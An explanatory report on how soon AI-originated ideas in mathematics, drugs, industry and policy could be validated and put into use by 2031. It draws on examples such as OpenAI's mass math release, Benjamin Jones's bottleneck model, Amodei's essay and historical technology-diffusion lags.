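# How soon ideas discovered by AI could be put into practice in science, industry and policy

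## What counts as an AI idea being put into practice

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose scientific hypotheses, drug molecules, algorithms, mathematical proofs and drafts of policy. Most of the newer systems build on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Many work as agents, which take a goal and some tools, then plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Someone then has to find out whether a proposal works, decide to adopt it and start using it. These steps take different amounts of time, and they largely determine how much AI's ideas can change in science, industry and government between December 2026 and the end of 2031.

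### From proposal to wide use

Most ideas that end up in use pass through five stages. First, a person or a system proposes the idea. A first test then shows whether it has promise, and larger, longer or more independent tests seek to confirm the result. Next, somebody with authority makes a decision, as when a drug regulator grants approval or an engineer signs off on new code. The last stage is wide use, which an idea may not reach. Validation covers the two testing stages. Enactment means real use outside the test setting, for example when doctors prescribe the drug, the code runs in production or the rule is in force.

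In an invented example, an AI system takes a day to propose a mixture for melting ice on roads that should corrode cars less than salt does. A laboratory spends a month testing the mixture in a cold chamber. Confirming the results on real roads takes 18 months because the highway agency wants to see how the mixture affects bridges and wells over two winters. The agency needs nine more months to add it to the list of permitted products, so the first county can spread it 28 months after the proposal. Most counties, though, have supply contracts and salt left in storage, and it takes another three years for the majority to switch. The mixture is therefore in wide use 64 months after the proposal.

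Suppose chemists working without AI would have needed six months to think of the same mixture. AI would then have cut the first stage from six months to a day, and the whole path from 70 months to 64, or about nine percent. The winters and the contracts are bottlenecks, steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become. The lag, meaning the calendar time between two stages, also depends on which stages one picks. This mixture reaches enactment well within five years but takes five years and four months to reach wide use.

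### Whose idea it is

An AI-originated idea is a proposal whose central content (the hypothesis, molecule, algorithm or rule) came from an AI system, even if people set the goal. The road mixture qualifies. If a chemist had thought of it and used a chatbot to search the literature, the idea would be AI-assisted. If the highway agency buys an AI program to route its trucks, it has adopted an AI product but has not put an AI-originated idea into practice.

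Figures on AI use often don't distinguish between adopting AI products and putting AI's ideas into practice. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, in which 637 American and British researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI. This is evidence that scientists have adopted AI products, but it doesn't show how many AI-originated ideas have come out of their laboratories or how many of those are in use.

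It can be hard to decide whether a drug counts as an AI idea. Zasocitinib, for example, is a pill that treats psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, by blocking a protein called TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to the Japanese company Takeda, which has completed the large trials and applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. The trade press mostly describes it as an AI drug. BioSpace calls it "designed with AI", and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* makes the claim in its headline.

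Nimbus is more careful about how it describes its drug. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the company assessed more than 13,000 compounds against a target that biologists already knew, combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, which calculates how molecules behave from physical principles. Nimbus identified the molecule in 2020. Its research president, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that the first AI drug to win approval is "not the term I would use" for it. AI-assisted seems the better fit by the definitions above, but there is no agreed standard for the label, and someone who thinks the molecule is the whole idea, and that the software found it, could reasonably disagree.

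The first "AI drug" may arrive in early 2027 if zasocitinib counts, but not until late 2029 at the earliest if we wait for rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. Rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label because its developers report that generative AI supplied both the biological target and the molecule. Its large confirmatory trial began only in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI cites a lead investigator who expects approval three to four years after that start if all goes well.

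Mathematics offers clearer cases of ideas that came from AI. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness. It adds that claiming human authorship would misrepresent the system's contribution. The model produced the central content, although people chose the problems.

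Some observers object to treating AI as a discoverer at all. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, discusses an announcement by the AI company Anthropic that a system of 950 agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. AI companies present such systems as discoverers, whereas critics hold that new knowledge comes from joint work and a growing set of tools, in which AI is one more instrument like the microscope. The critics have a point about credit. For questions of timing, the narrower practical danger is that a loose label credits AI with the track record of projects that people began long before.

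### Two readings of "within five years"

Under the existing-ideas reading, the question is whether ideas that AI has already produced will be in use by the end of 2031. Under the new-ideas reading, the question is whether an idea that AI produces from now on can go from proposal to use within five years. A drug can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

Zasocitinib does exactly that, if the dispute over its label is set aside. The FDA should decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the agency approves it, doctors could be prescribing it more than four years before the end of 2031. But Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, six or seven years before the decision, which is too long for the new-ideas reading. The lag is longer still if counted from the start of Nimbus's program.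 BioPharma Dive reported that the company had been working on a TYK2 drug for a decade when it moved to capitalize on the approval of a rival pill in September 2022, which would make the lag nearer fifteen years.

A molecule that an AI system proposes tomorrow would have to go through three phases of human trials to become a drug. According to the FDA, Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, typically takes several months. Phase 2, which looks for first signs of benefit, takes several months to two years, and Phase 3, the large confirmatory test, takes one to four years. The trials therefore take between two years and well over six, not counting the laboratory work before them and the regulator's review afterward. Finishing in five years is possible in theory, but only if nearly every step runs at the short end of its range.

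The existing-ideas reading is easier to satisfy because many of the ideas it covers were proposed years ago. A run of approvals in 2028 would mostly reflect proposals from around 2020, so it would be weak evidence of how quickly ideas from 2026 will be put into practice. For an algorithm, the two readings can differ very little, since an engineer may be able to test it and start using it within months.

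### Ideas in bulk

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Roughly one in eleven therefore yielded a solution or progress. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The release presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that the average result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

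OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

Mathematicians have an unusual aid in Lean, a formal language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the October work has a complete Lean certificate. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows that people still have to check that the code states the theorem in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is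 greater than 2) that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that never states the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Then the code has to run. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at 13 million lines that formalize a proof of Fermat's theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even in mathematics, the field where results are easiest to confirm, checking a proof can take this much computing power. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

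A correct proof may also have no practical use. Perhaps the most striking paper in the batch narrows the region where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which bears on how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as none, because the algorithms it would improve already have fast versions. Mathematicians can still build on a result quickly. By August 2026, OpenAI could list five follow-up papers to a result it had announced in May. But a tally of solved problems counts ideas that have passed some testing, and many of them will never be used outside research.

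Three months before the October release, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) divided research into coming up with ideas, searching for the best candidate solution, and validation. Agents already help with the first two. AlphaEvolve, one of the company's systems, generates many candidate programs, keeps those that score highest and makes new ones from them, without human attention. It can do so only where an automated evaluator exists, meaning a program that scores a solution without human judgement or a physical experiment. For a new catalyst, the top scorers are only leads, because a chemist still has to make the material and measure it. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation, the essay argues that conjectures have become easy to produce, while refutations still need equipment, institutions and time. It concludes that the gap between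 the two is widening in most disciplines.

The essay is based on conversations with ten of Google DeepMind's own staff. The company builds the agents in question and wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity, so the essay's diagnosis calls for some caution. But Cory-Wright, of Imperial College London, reaches much the same view in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*. Gamble also notes that nearly half the researchers in the survey of 637 reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, although Google co-wrote that study too and the researchers were reporting their own impressions.

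A backlog of untested ideas is arguably nothing new, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that most scientists never lacked ideas and struggle mainly to choose among them. AI may have improved that choice in one case, where two of three liver drugs suggested by the company's Co-Scientist agent worked in cell tests and neither of an expert's two picks did. Better choices seem likely to produce more successes. If the share of tests that succeed doubles, the same laboratory produces twice as many. But better choices would do much less to shorten the delay before an idea is put into practice, because a good candidate takes as long to grow, dose and follow up as a bad one, and a five-year deadline applies to each idea separately.

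### Where the test happens

How long validation takes depends mainly on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

| Where the test happens | Typical first test | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
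| On a computer | A proof check or an automated score | Computing power, then human review |
| In a laboratory | A trial on cells or a material sample | Growth and reaction times, bench space |
| In human bodies | A Phase 1 safety trial | Recruitment, and how slowly a disease changes |
| In a political process | A pilot in one district or agency | Budgets, votes, elections and courts |

A computer test can be enough to show whether an idea works if the idea can be fully checked on a computer, as a proof or a sorting algorithm can. For a molecule, the same kind of test gives only a prediction, so the idea then moves to the next row of the table. A drug has to pass through the first three rows in turn, so a faster computer stage may barely change when it becomes available. Robots can run more laboratory experiments at once, but Google DeepMind points out that cell lines still need time to grow.

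Adoption depends less on test results in policy than in science or industry. A regulator that receives strong trial results for a drug has a duty to rule on them, but a legislature can ignore strong results from a pilot program for a decade, or pass an untested rule within a week. A policy devised by AI could therefore be enacted faster than any drug could be approved, and its quick enactment would be little evidence that it works.

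## Economic models of how much faster ideas speed up results

Economists have modeled how much faster research would go if AI took over some of its steps while others stayed slow. Researchers have measured few of the quantities in these models, so the models can't give a date, but they show which assumptions lead to a large acceleration and which to a small one. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) presents the model closest to the question here, because it deals with research itself and applies to one field at a time.

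### Tasks, costs and bottlenecks

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a set of tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, scientists find a mutation that drives the tumor, work out the structure of the protein involved, look for a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which Jones represents with θ.

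The parameter θ determines how the tasks combine. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with a productivity of 1, and AI becomes infinitely productive at one of them. The ordinary average is then infinite. The harmonic average, which corresponds to θ = −1, is only 2, because it gives more weight to low values. As θ falls toward minus infinity, the result falls toward 1, the productivity of the worse task. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones compared research to a rocket with a thousand parts, which can't fly without an engine however good the other parts are.

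The best evidence on theta comes from a 2019 study in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. The estimates come from comparing teams of people, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

Jones then assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks so as to make the most progress. The result is this formula:

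rate of progress = ζ · Z^(φ − 1) · D / [γ · (μ/M)^b + (1 − γ) · (w/H)^b]^(1/b)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | The outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a certain cancer (the formula gives its proportional growth) |
| D | The research budget |
| γ (gamma) | The share of tasks that machines, including AI, perform |
| M | The average productivity of machines at their tasks |
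| H | The productivity of people |
| μ (mu) | The price of a unit of machine input |
| w | The researchers' wage |
| b | Shorthand for θ/(θ − 1), which is ½ when θ = −1 |
| φ (phi) | Whether progress gets easier or harder as Z improves |
| ζ (zeta) | A scaling constant |

In the formula, μ/M is the cost of having a machine do a unit of work, and w/H is the cost of having a person do it. The bracket combines these into an average cost of research, and progress is the budget divided by that cost. Better AI lowers the first term in the bracket but not the second.

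### A worked example

Suppose AI performs half the tasks in a field, and a unit of work costs 1 whether AI or people do it. With θ = −1, the bracket is 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √1 = 1, and squaring it gives an average cost of 1. If AI becomes a hundred times more productive, its unit cost falls to 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so the bracket becomes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The square of that is about 0.30, so the same budget buys about 3.3 times as much progress. As AI's productivity rises without limit, the bracket approaches 0.5, its square approaches 0.25, and the speedup approaches a limit of 4.

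| Share of tasks AI performs | Bottlenecks | AI 100 times more productive | AI unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | θ = −1 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | θ = −1 | 28 times | 100 times |
| 50% | Strictest possible | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | Strictest possible | 9.2 times | 10 times |

In the first row, going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one adds little. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from half to nine-tenths raises the limit from 4 to 100. Large accelerations therefore depend more on how many kinds of work AI can do than on how well it does them.

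Once the automated half of the work costs nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, which doubles the resources for each remaining task. The limit is therefore 4, the harmonic average of 2 and infinity, rather than 2, the harmonic average of 1 and infinity. With the strictest bottlenecks, the entire gain comes from this shift in spending.

Jones's model measures progress per research dollar. This matters a lot for a five-year deadline because doubling the money can buy twice as many incubators but can't make the cells in them divide twice as fast.

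### Jones's own estimates

Jones starts from current spending instead of the break-even point. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, which leaves a third for equipment, buildings and materials. If all the machines that third pays for became infinitely productive while people kept their present tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25 with θ = −1. But AI can't replace a telescope or a centrifuge. If it can do only half of the non-labor tasks, the limit drops to a factor of 1.44.

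The speedup grows quickly once AI also takes over work that people do now. If machines had unlimited productivity, taking over a quarter of people's research tasks would give a fourfold speedup, and taking over 90% would give a 225-fold speedup. A tenfold speedup, Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, requires AI to do at least about half of people's tasks. If AI does 60% of them, machines must be about a hundred times more productive than now to reach that threshold. If it does 80%, they must be about ten times more productive.

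Jones expects the largest gains where thinking makes up nearly all the work, as in pure mathematics and software design. In drug development and particle physics, experiments take up so much of the work that even superintelligence might speed it up only modestly. Jones cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which radically improved one important task but hasn't sped up drug design as a whole by very much. Similarly, a computer can run a regression in seconds that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy ten times faster than they used to.

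The degree–diameter problem shows how fast a field can move when all the work is done on computers. The problem is to find the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a set number of steps apart. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best answers for 126 versions of it. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory counted 192 broken records in that table between January and October 7, 2026, spread over 80 of the versions. DeBardeleben cautions that the older log is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible. Still, Jones's model would predict this kind of rapid progress.

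In other fields, the share of tasks that AI now performs is hard to measure. Jones proposes using benchmarks that break real research into small pieces. When Jones wrote in September 2025, the best system could do 21% of the pieces in one of these benchmarks, but AI has improved a lot since then. More recent figures tend to measure activity. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Agents may spend many of those hours on work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so the figure doesn't mean that AI performs three-quarters of the tasks.

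Jones's figures describe the speedup immediately after AI improves, with the state of knowledge held fixed. Even if the initial effect of a burst of AI progress were large, it would probably shrink over time, because in computer chips and in the economy as a whole, each further proportional gain has taken more research than the last.

### Why cheaper research can still take years

Suppose a product takes ten years to go from first idea to general use, with three years of design followed by seven of testing and rollout. If AI made the design instant, the product would still take seven years, which is 30% less time but would miss a five-year deadline by two years. Halving the time for testing and rollout, with no help from AI in design, would save slightly more, cutting the total to six and a half years.

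Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s] times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster makes the whole process 1.235 times faster, and making it instant raises that to 1.25. The formula is the same as the strictest version of Jones's model, with shares of time in place of shares of tasks.

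*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by the biologist Blekhman, applies the law to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman says the main delays are the 12 to 18 months between a grant application and the money, the many months it takes to breed mice with the right genes, and the years it takes to recruit patients. The 5% is an illustration, and the share varies between projects. AI can also help with other tasks, such as drafting the grant application, but the wait for the funder's answer would remain.

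*Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges that real projects aren't strictly serial either. Engineers can begin tests before a design is final, and a company can build a factory while its trials are still running. This overlap shortens the project without speeding up any single stage, but it risks wasting money if the product fails.

The two calculations are consistent, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. It finishes one project a year, each after seven years of testing. AI makes its research four times as productive per dollar, so from January 2027 it starts four projects a year instead of one. Its progress has quadrupled by Jones's measure, but the first extra results don't arrive until January 2034. The new-ideas reading depends on whether anything shortens the seven years.

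### The case for a compressed century

The best-known argument that AI will shorten the delay between discovering an idea and using it is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that once "powerful AI" arrives, it will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei uses "powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks and direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

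The essay concedes a good deal to the skeptics. Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding one more unit of something while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply. Amodei lists what that might be:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed pace and many experiments have to follow one another;
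- data, which particle physicists lack because accelerators produce so little of it;
- complexity, as in chaotic systems that no intelligence can predict far ahead;
- human constraints such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei replies that these limits are strict at first but loosen as AI finds ways around them. An AI might develop a test in a dish that replaces an experiment on live animals, or help build the bigger accelerator. Much of his argument rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often more than one each, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years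 to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei infers that talent is scarcer than laboratory time and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

The CRISPR example is persuasive about the delay before researchers had the idea, but less persuasive about the delay afterwards, because they still had to improve the method's accuracy and adapt it to different types of cell before they could use it safely in people. Amodei accepts that such delays set a minimum time for progress, and is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

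Amodei and Jones disagree less than their tone suggests. Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years is a tenfold speedup, the same threshold Jones uses. With θ = −1, Jones's model allows that speedup if AI takes over somewhat more than half of what researchers now do. Jones replies to Amodei that millions of cheap geniuses would fall short if more than half of the human tasks can't be done on a computer. Amodei, however, assumes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out. Their disagreement depends on whether having AI direct experiments would remove the bottleneck, or whether the AI would still have to wait for the experiments to be done.

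### Ways around the wait

Amodei suggests several ways of getting more out of the same laboratory hours, which differ in how much time they save. Running experiments in parallel mainly raises the number of results. It saves time only when scientists would otherwise test candidates one after another. If a team would have spent a year on each of three materials and succeeded with the last, testing all three at once gives the answer after one year instead of three. That doesn't work if the team needs the first result to design the second material.

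Choosing experiments better can reduce the number of rounds of testing. Suppose the seven years of testing and rollout consist of four one-year rounds of tests and three years of rollout. If AI learns enough from each round to skip two of them, and design is instant, the whole process takes five years. This is probably the most plausible way for AI to meet a five-year deadline in laboratory science, though it doesn't shorten the rollout.

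The largest potential gain comes from new measuring tools that could shorten the test itself. But someone must first invent the tool and show that its quick reading predicts the slow outcome. That check may be fast if old records or stored samples can settle it; otherwise, the first users still have to wait for the slow outcome. Amodei runs into this problem when he predicts that AI could double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years. He acknowledges in a footnote that we might not know by then that it had happened.

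The startup Capable says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, got protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that the speed didn't come from AI. It equally supports Amodei's view that determined people can remove delays that seem permanent, since much of the usual wait evidently came from queues and paperwork. The data from that first day are only an initial test, and a drug that works in patients is still a long way off.

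Robots can also remove some of the laboratory delay. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, which automate repeated experiments and measurements, but notes that a person usually still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth doing. DeBardeleben adds that these laboratories help most where samples and procedures can be standardized, and much less where scientists depend on unique observations or large shared facilities.

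Clinical trials are the hardest part of Amodei's timetable, and experts dispute the essay's suggestion that a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. Even if Amodei is right, what the essay calls an aggressive timeline puts its medical advances 7 to 12 years after publication, between late 2031 and late 2036. Counting from December 2026 gives almost the same range. So someone who accepts the whole argument should expect most of the compressed century to arrive after 2031.

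The forecast could be too optimistic or too cautious. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, observe that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic and that bold timelines help them raise money. On the forum LessWrong, a critic in the thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace* objects that Amodei is too cautious, because his essay seems to assume that AI will stay only somewhat smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei argues that even smarter systems would soon run into the same non-intellectual limits. His argument is convincing when biology fixes how long a test takes, but less so for the number of tests, which smarter systems might well reduce.

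### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones of Stanford and Tonetti (2026) apply the same logic to national income in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where they call the slow tasks "weak links". They assume tighter bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones does, equivalent to a theta of about −2.3. In their model, if AI became infinitely productive at everything that software does now, about 2% of the American economy, output would rise by less than 2%. If it became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, output would rise by roughly 18%.

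Those figures hold everything else fixed. Charles Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060.

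The historical half of Charles Jones and Tonetti's work supports the lesson of the worked example. They estimate that US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950. The estimate is shaky because they got their automation rates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a method they call "heroic measurement". Their main estimate is that machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but halving the automation rates cuts that gap to 0.1 points.

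Critics think the model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that innovation in the model improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey adds that the model omits AI that improves AI and a growing stock of digital workers. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones considers, because automation will come sooner. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), another recent model allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is over how quickly AI will take on new tasks, which modelers mostly assume or extrapolate from the past.

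How the stages combine is also an assumption. Agrawal and colleagues split science into four stages (posing questions, generating ideas, designing and testing) and multiply their productivities together. They warn that any stage can become a bottleneck, but taken literally, their model implies that a tenfold gain in generating ideas makes all of science ten times as productive. Such gains have no ceiling in their model, but they do in Benjamin Jones's.

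DeBardeleben raises what may be the best objection to all such ceilings: capable AI should make checking cheaper too, since much of checking is reasoning. The reply is that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and only an institution can take responsibility for approving a drug or a reactor. That seems right, but these limits are a smaller bottleneck than testing as a whole. Analysis, paperwork and trial planning could all get faster, and the seven years in the example surely include some of each.

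National income is a crude measure of change over five years, since doctors could prescribe a new drug to millions of people without any visible effect on growth. But the debate about growth does point to a delay that begins after research has succeeded. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth stayed weak. One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), cites research by Teresa Fort and colleagues that contradicts this. In more than four decades of company data, they found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and still turn them into growth about as well, but that broader trends have slowed all firms down. EIG suspects that one of those trends is the slower spread of ideas from leading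 companies to the rest. If so, a surge of ideas from AI could speed up growth at the companies that have them but take much longer to reach everyone else.

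## How long earlier ideas and technologies took to spread

To estimate how soon people will use AI's ideas, a forecaster might start with a base rate, the typical outcome in similar past cases. Policymakers often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. Countries have taken about 45 years on average to adopt major technologies after their invention. American factories didn't get half their power from electricity until almost four decades after the first power stations opened. These figures measure periods with different start and end points, and a forecaster who picks one without checking how researchers calculated it could be wrong by decades.

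### The 17-year figure

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of delays in health research. Three of the studies gave a figure of 17 years, but they measured different things. One traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, which spanned 17 years for three of the advances. Another, a book on the drug industry, gave 17 years as the longest time from discovery to market and 12 as the average. The third added up other researchers' estimates for separate stages. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that including the full range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

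The agreement may be a coincidence, or it may come from the records. Citation indexes and people's memories rarely go back far enough to reveal very long lags, which limits how long the estimates can be. Individual lags also vary widely around the averages. The research behind British clinical guidelines had a median age of eight years, but some of it was 49 years old. Only one of the 23 studies followed research through to its use in practice. Most of the others stopped at a publication, a guideline or a regulator's approval.

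Morris and colleagues also argue that some delay is useful because it gives time to find out whether a treatment is safe and works. After the evidence supported clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, experts took six years to recommend them. But doctors also gave heart patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it helped. Unnecessary delay still lowers the return on research. A study of British heart research put the yearly return from better health at 9%, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return would be 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

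### Adoption across countries

In a 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn estimated when each of 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. The average lag after invention was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the final version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45 years.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how usage grew later. Their equation for the logarithm of usage includes ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. This term rises by roughly 1/(t − T) a year, so it adds about ten times as much growth five years after adoption as after fifty. If growth in a country is still slowing sharply, the country probably started recently. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships for trade in 1813, 25 years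 after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina followed in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

Comin and Hobijn dropped almost a third of their 1,278 estimates of adoption lags because their method dated a country's adoption of a technology more than ten years before its invention. In the remaining data, differences between technologies explain 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries only 18%. A forecaster therefore learns more from the lags of technologies similar to the idea than from the overall average.

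*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Event that starts the count | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Invention, 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | Invention, 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | First silicon solar cell, 1954 | 56 |
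| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | Invention, 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | Invention, 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | First commercial service, 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that lags were 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend began long before computers. But the table exaggerates the change. The count for 4G starts when Norwegian customers could already buy it, after years of engineering, whereas the count for solar power starts with a laboratory device. The 4G figure is also based on how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. And because the data end in 2023, no country could show a 4G lag of more than 14 years. Fink and colleagues also find the trend among technologies from before 1990, however, so it doesn't depend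 on these recent cases.

A country can adopt a technology early without using it widely. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how widely they use them.

### What delayed the electric factory

The economic historian Paul David used the electrification of American factories to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s, a comparison he revisits in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. Electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories by the end of the 1880s and roughly 5% by 1899. The share passed 50% only around 1919 and reached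 nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Even so, Devine (1983), whose research David built on, called the switch from steam "perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use".

A steam-powered factory had a central engine that drove its machines through heavy shafts and belts. Owners saw no profit in scrapping this equipment while it still worked. Many added electric motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines, so the factory's layout stayed much the same. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Without the overhead shafts, a company could put up a lighter, single-story building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

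That required new buildings, new ways of working and people who knew how to plan them. David (1990), quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), explains that the country first had to build up a body of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers. Regulation also mattered, as electricity became much cheaper after utilities largely escaped the control of town governments and could build regional networks.

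Factory productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright attribute only part of this acceleration to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and hourly wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices, which gave companies a strong reason to get more out of each worker. The four-decade delay therefore depended partly on circumstances, and it might have been shorter in a country with more expensive labor or better utilities.

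Most of these obstacles disappear when an idea fits into an existing system. A doctor can prescribe a new pill in place of an old one without reorganizing the clinic, and a weather service can run an AI model on observations it already collects. England began screening for swellings of the main abdominal artery soon after a policy decision in 2008, and the program quickly grew to cover 300,000 people a year.

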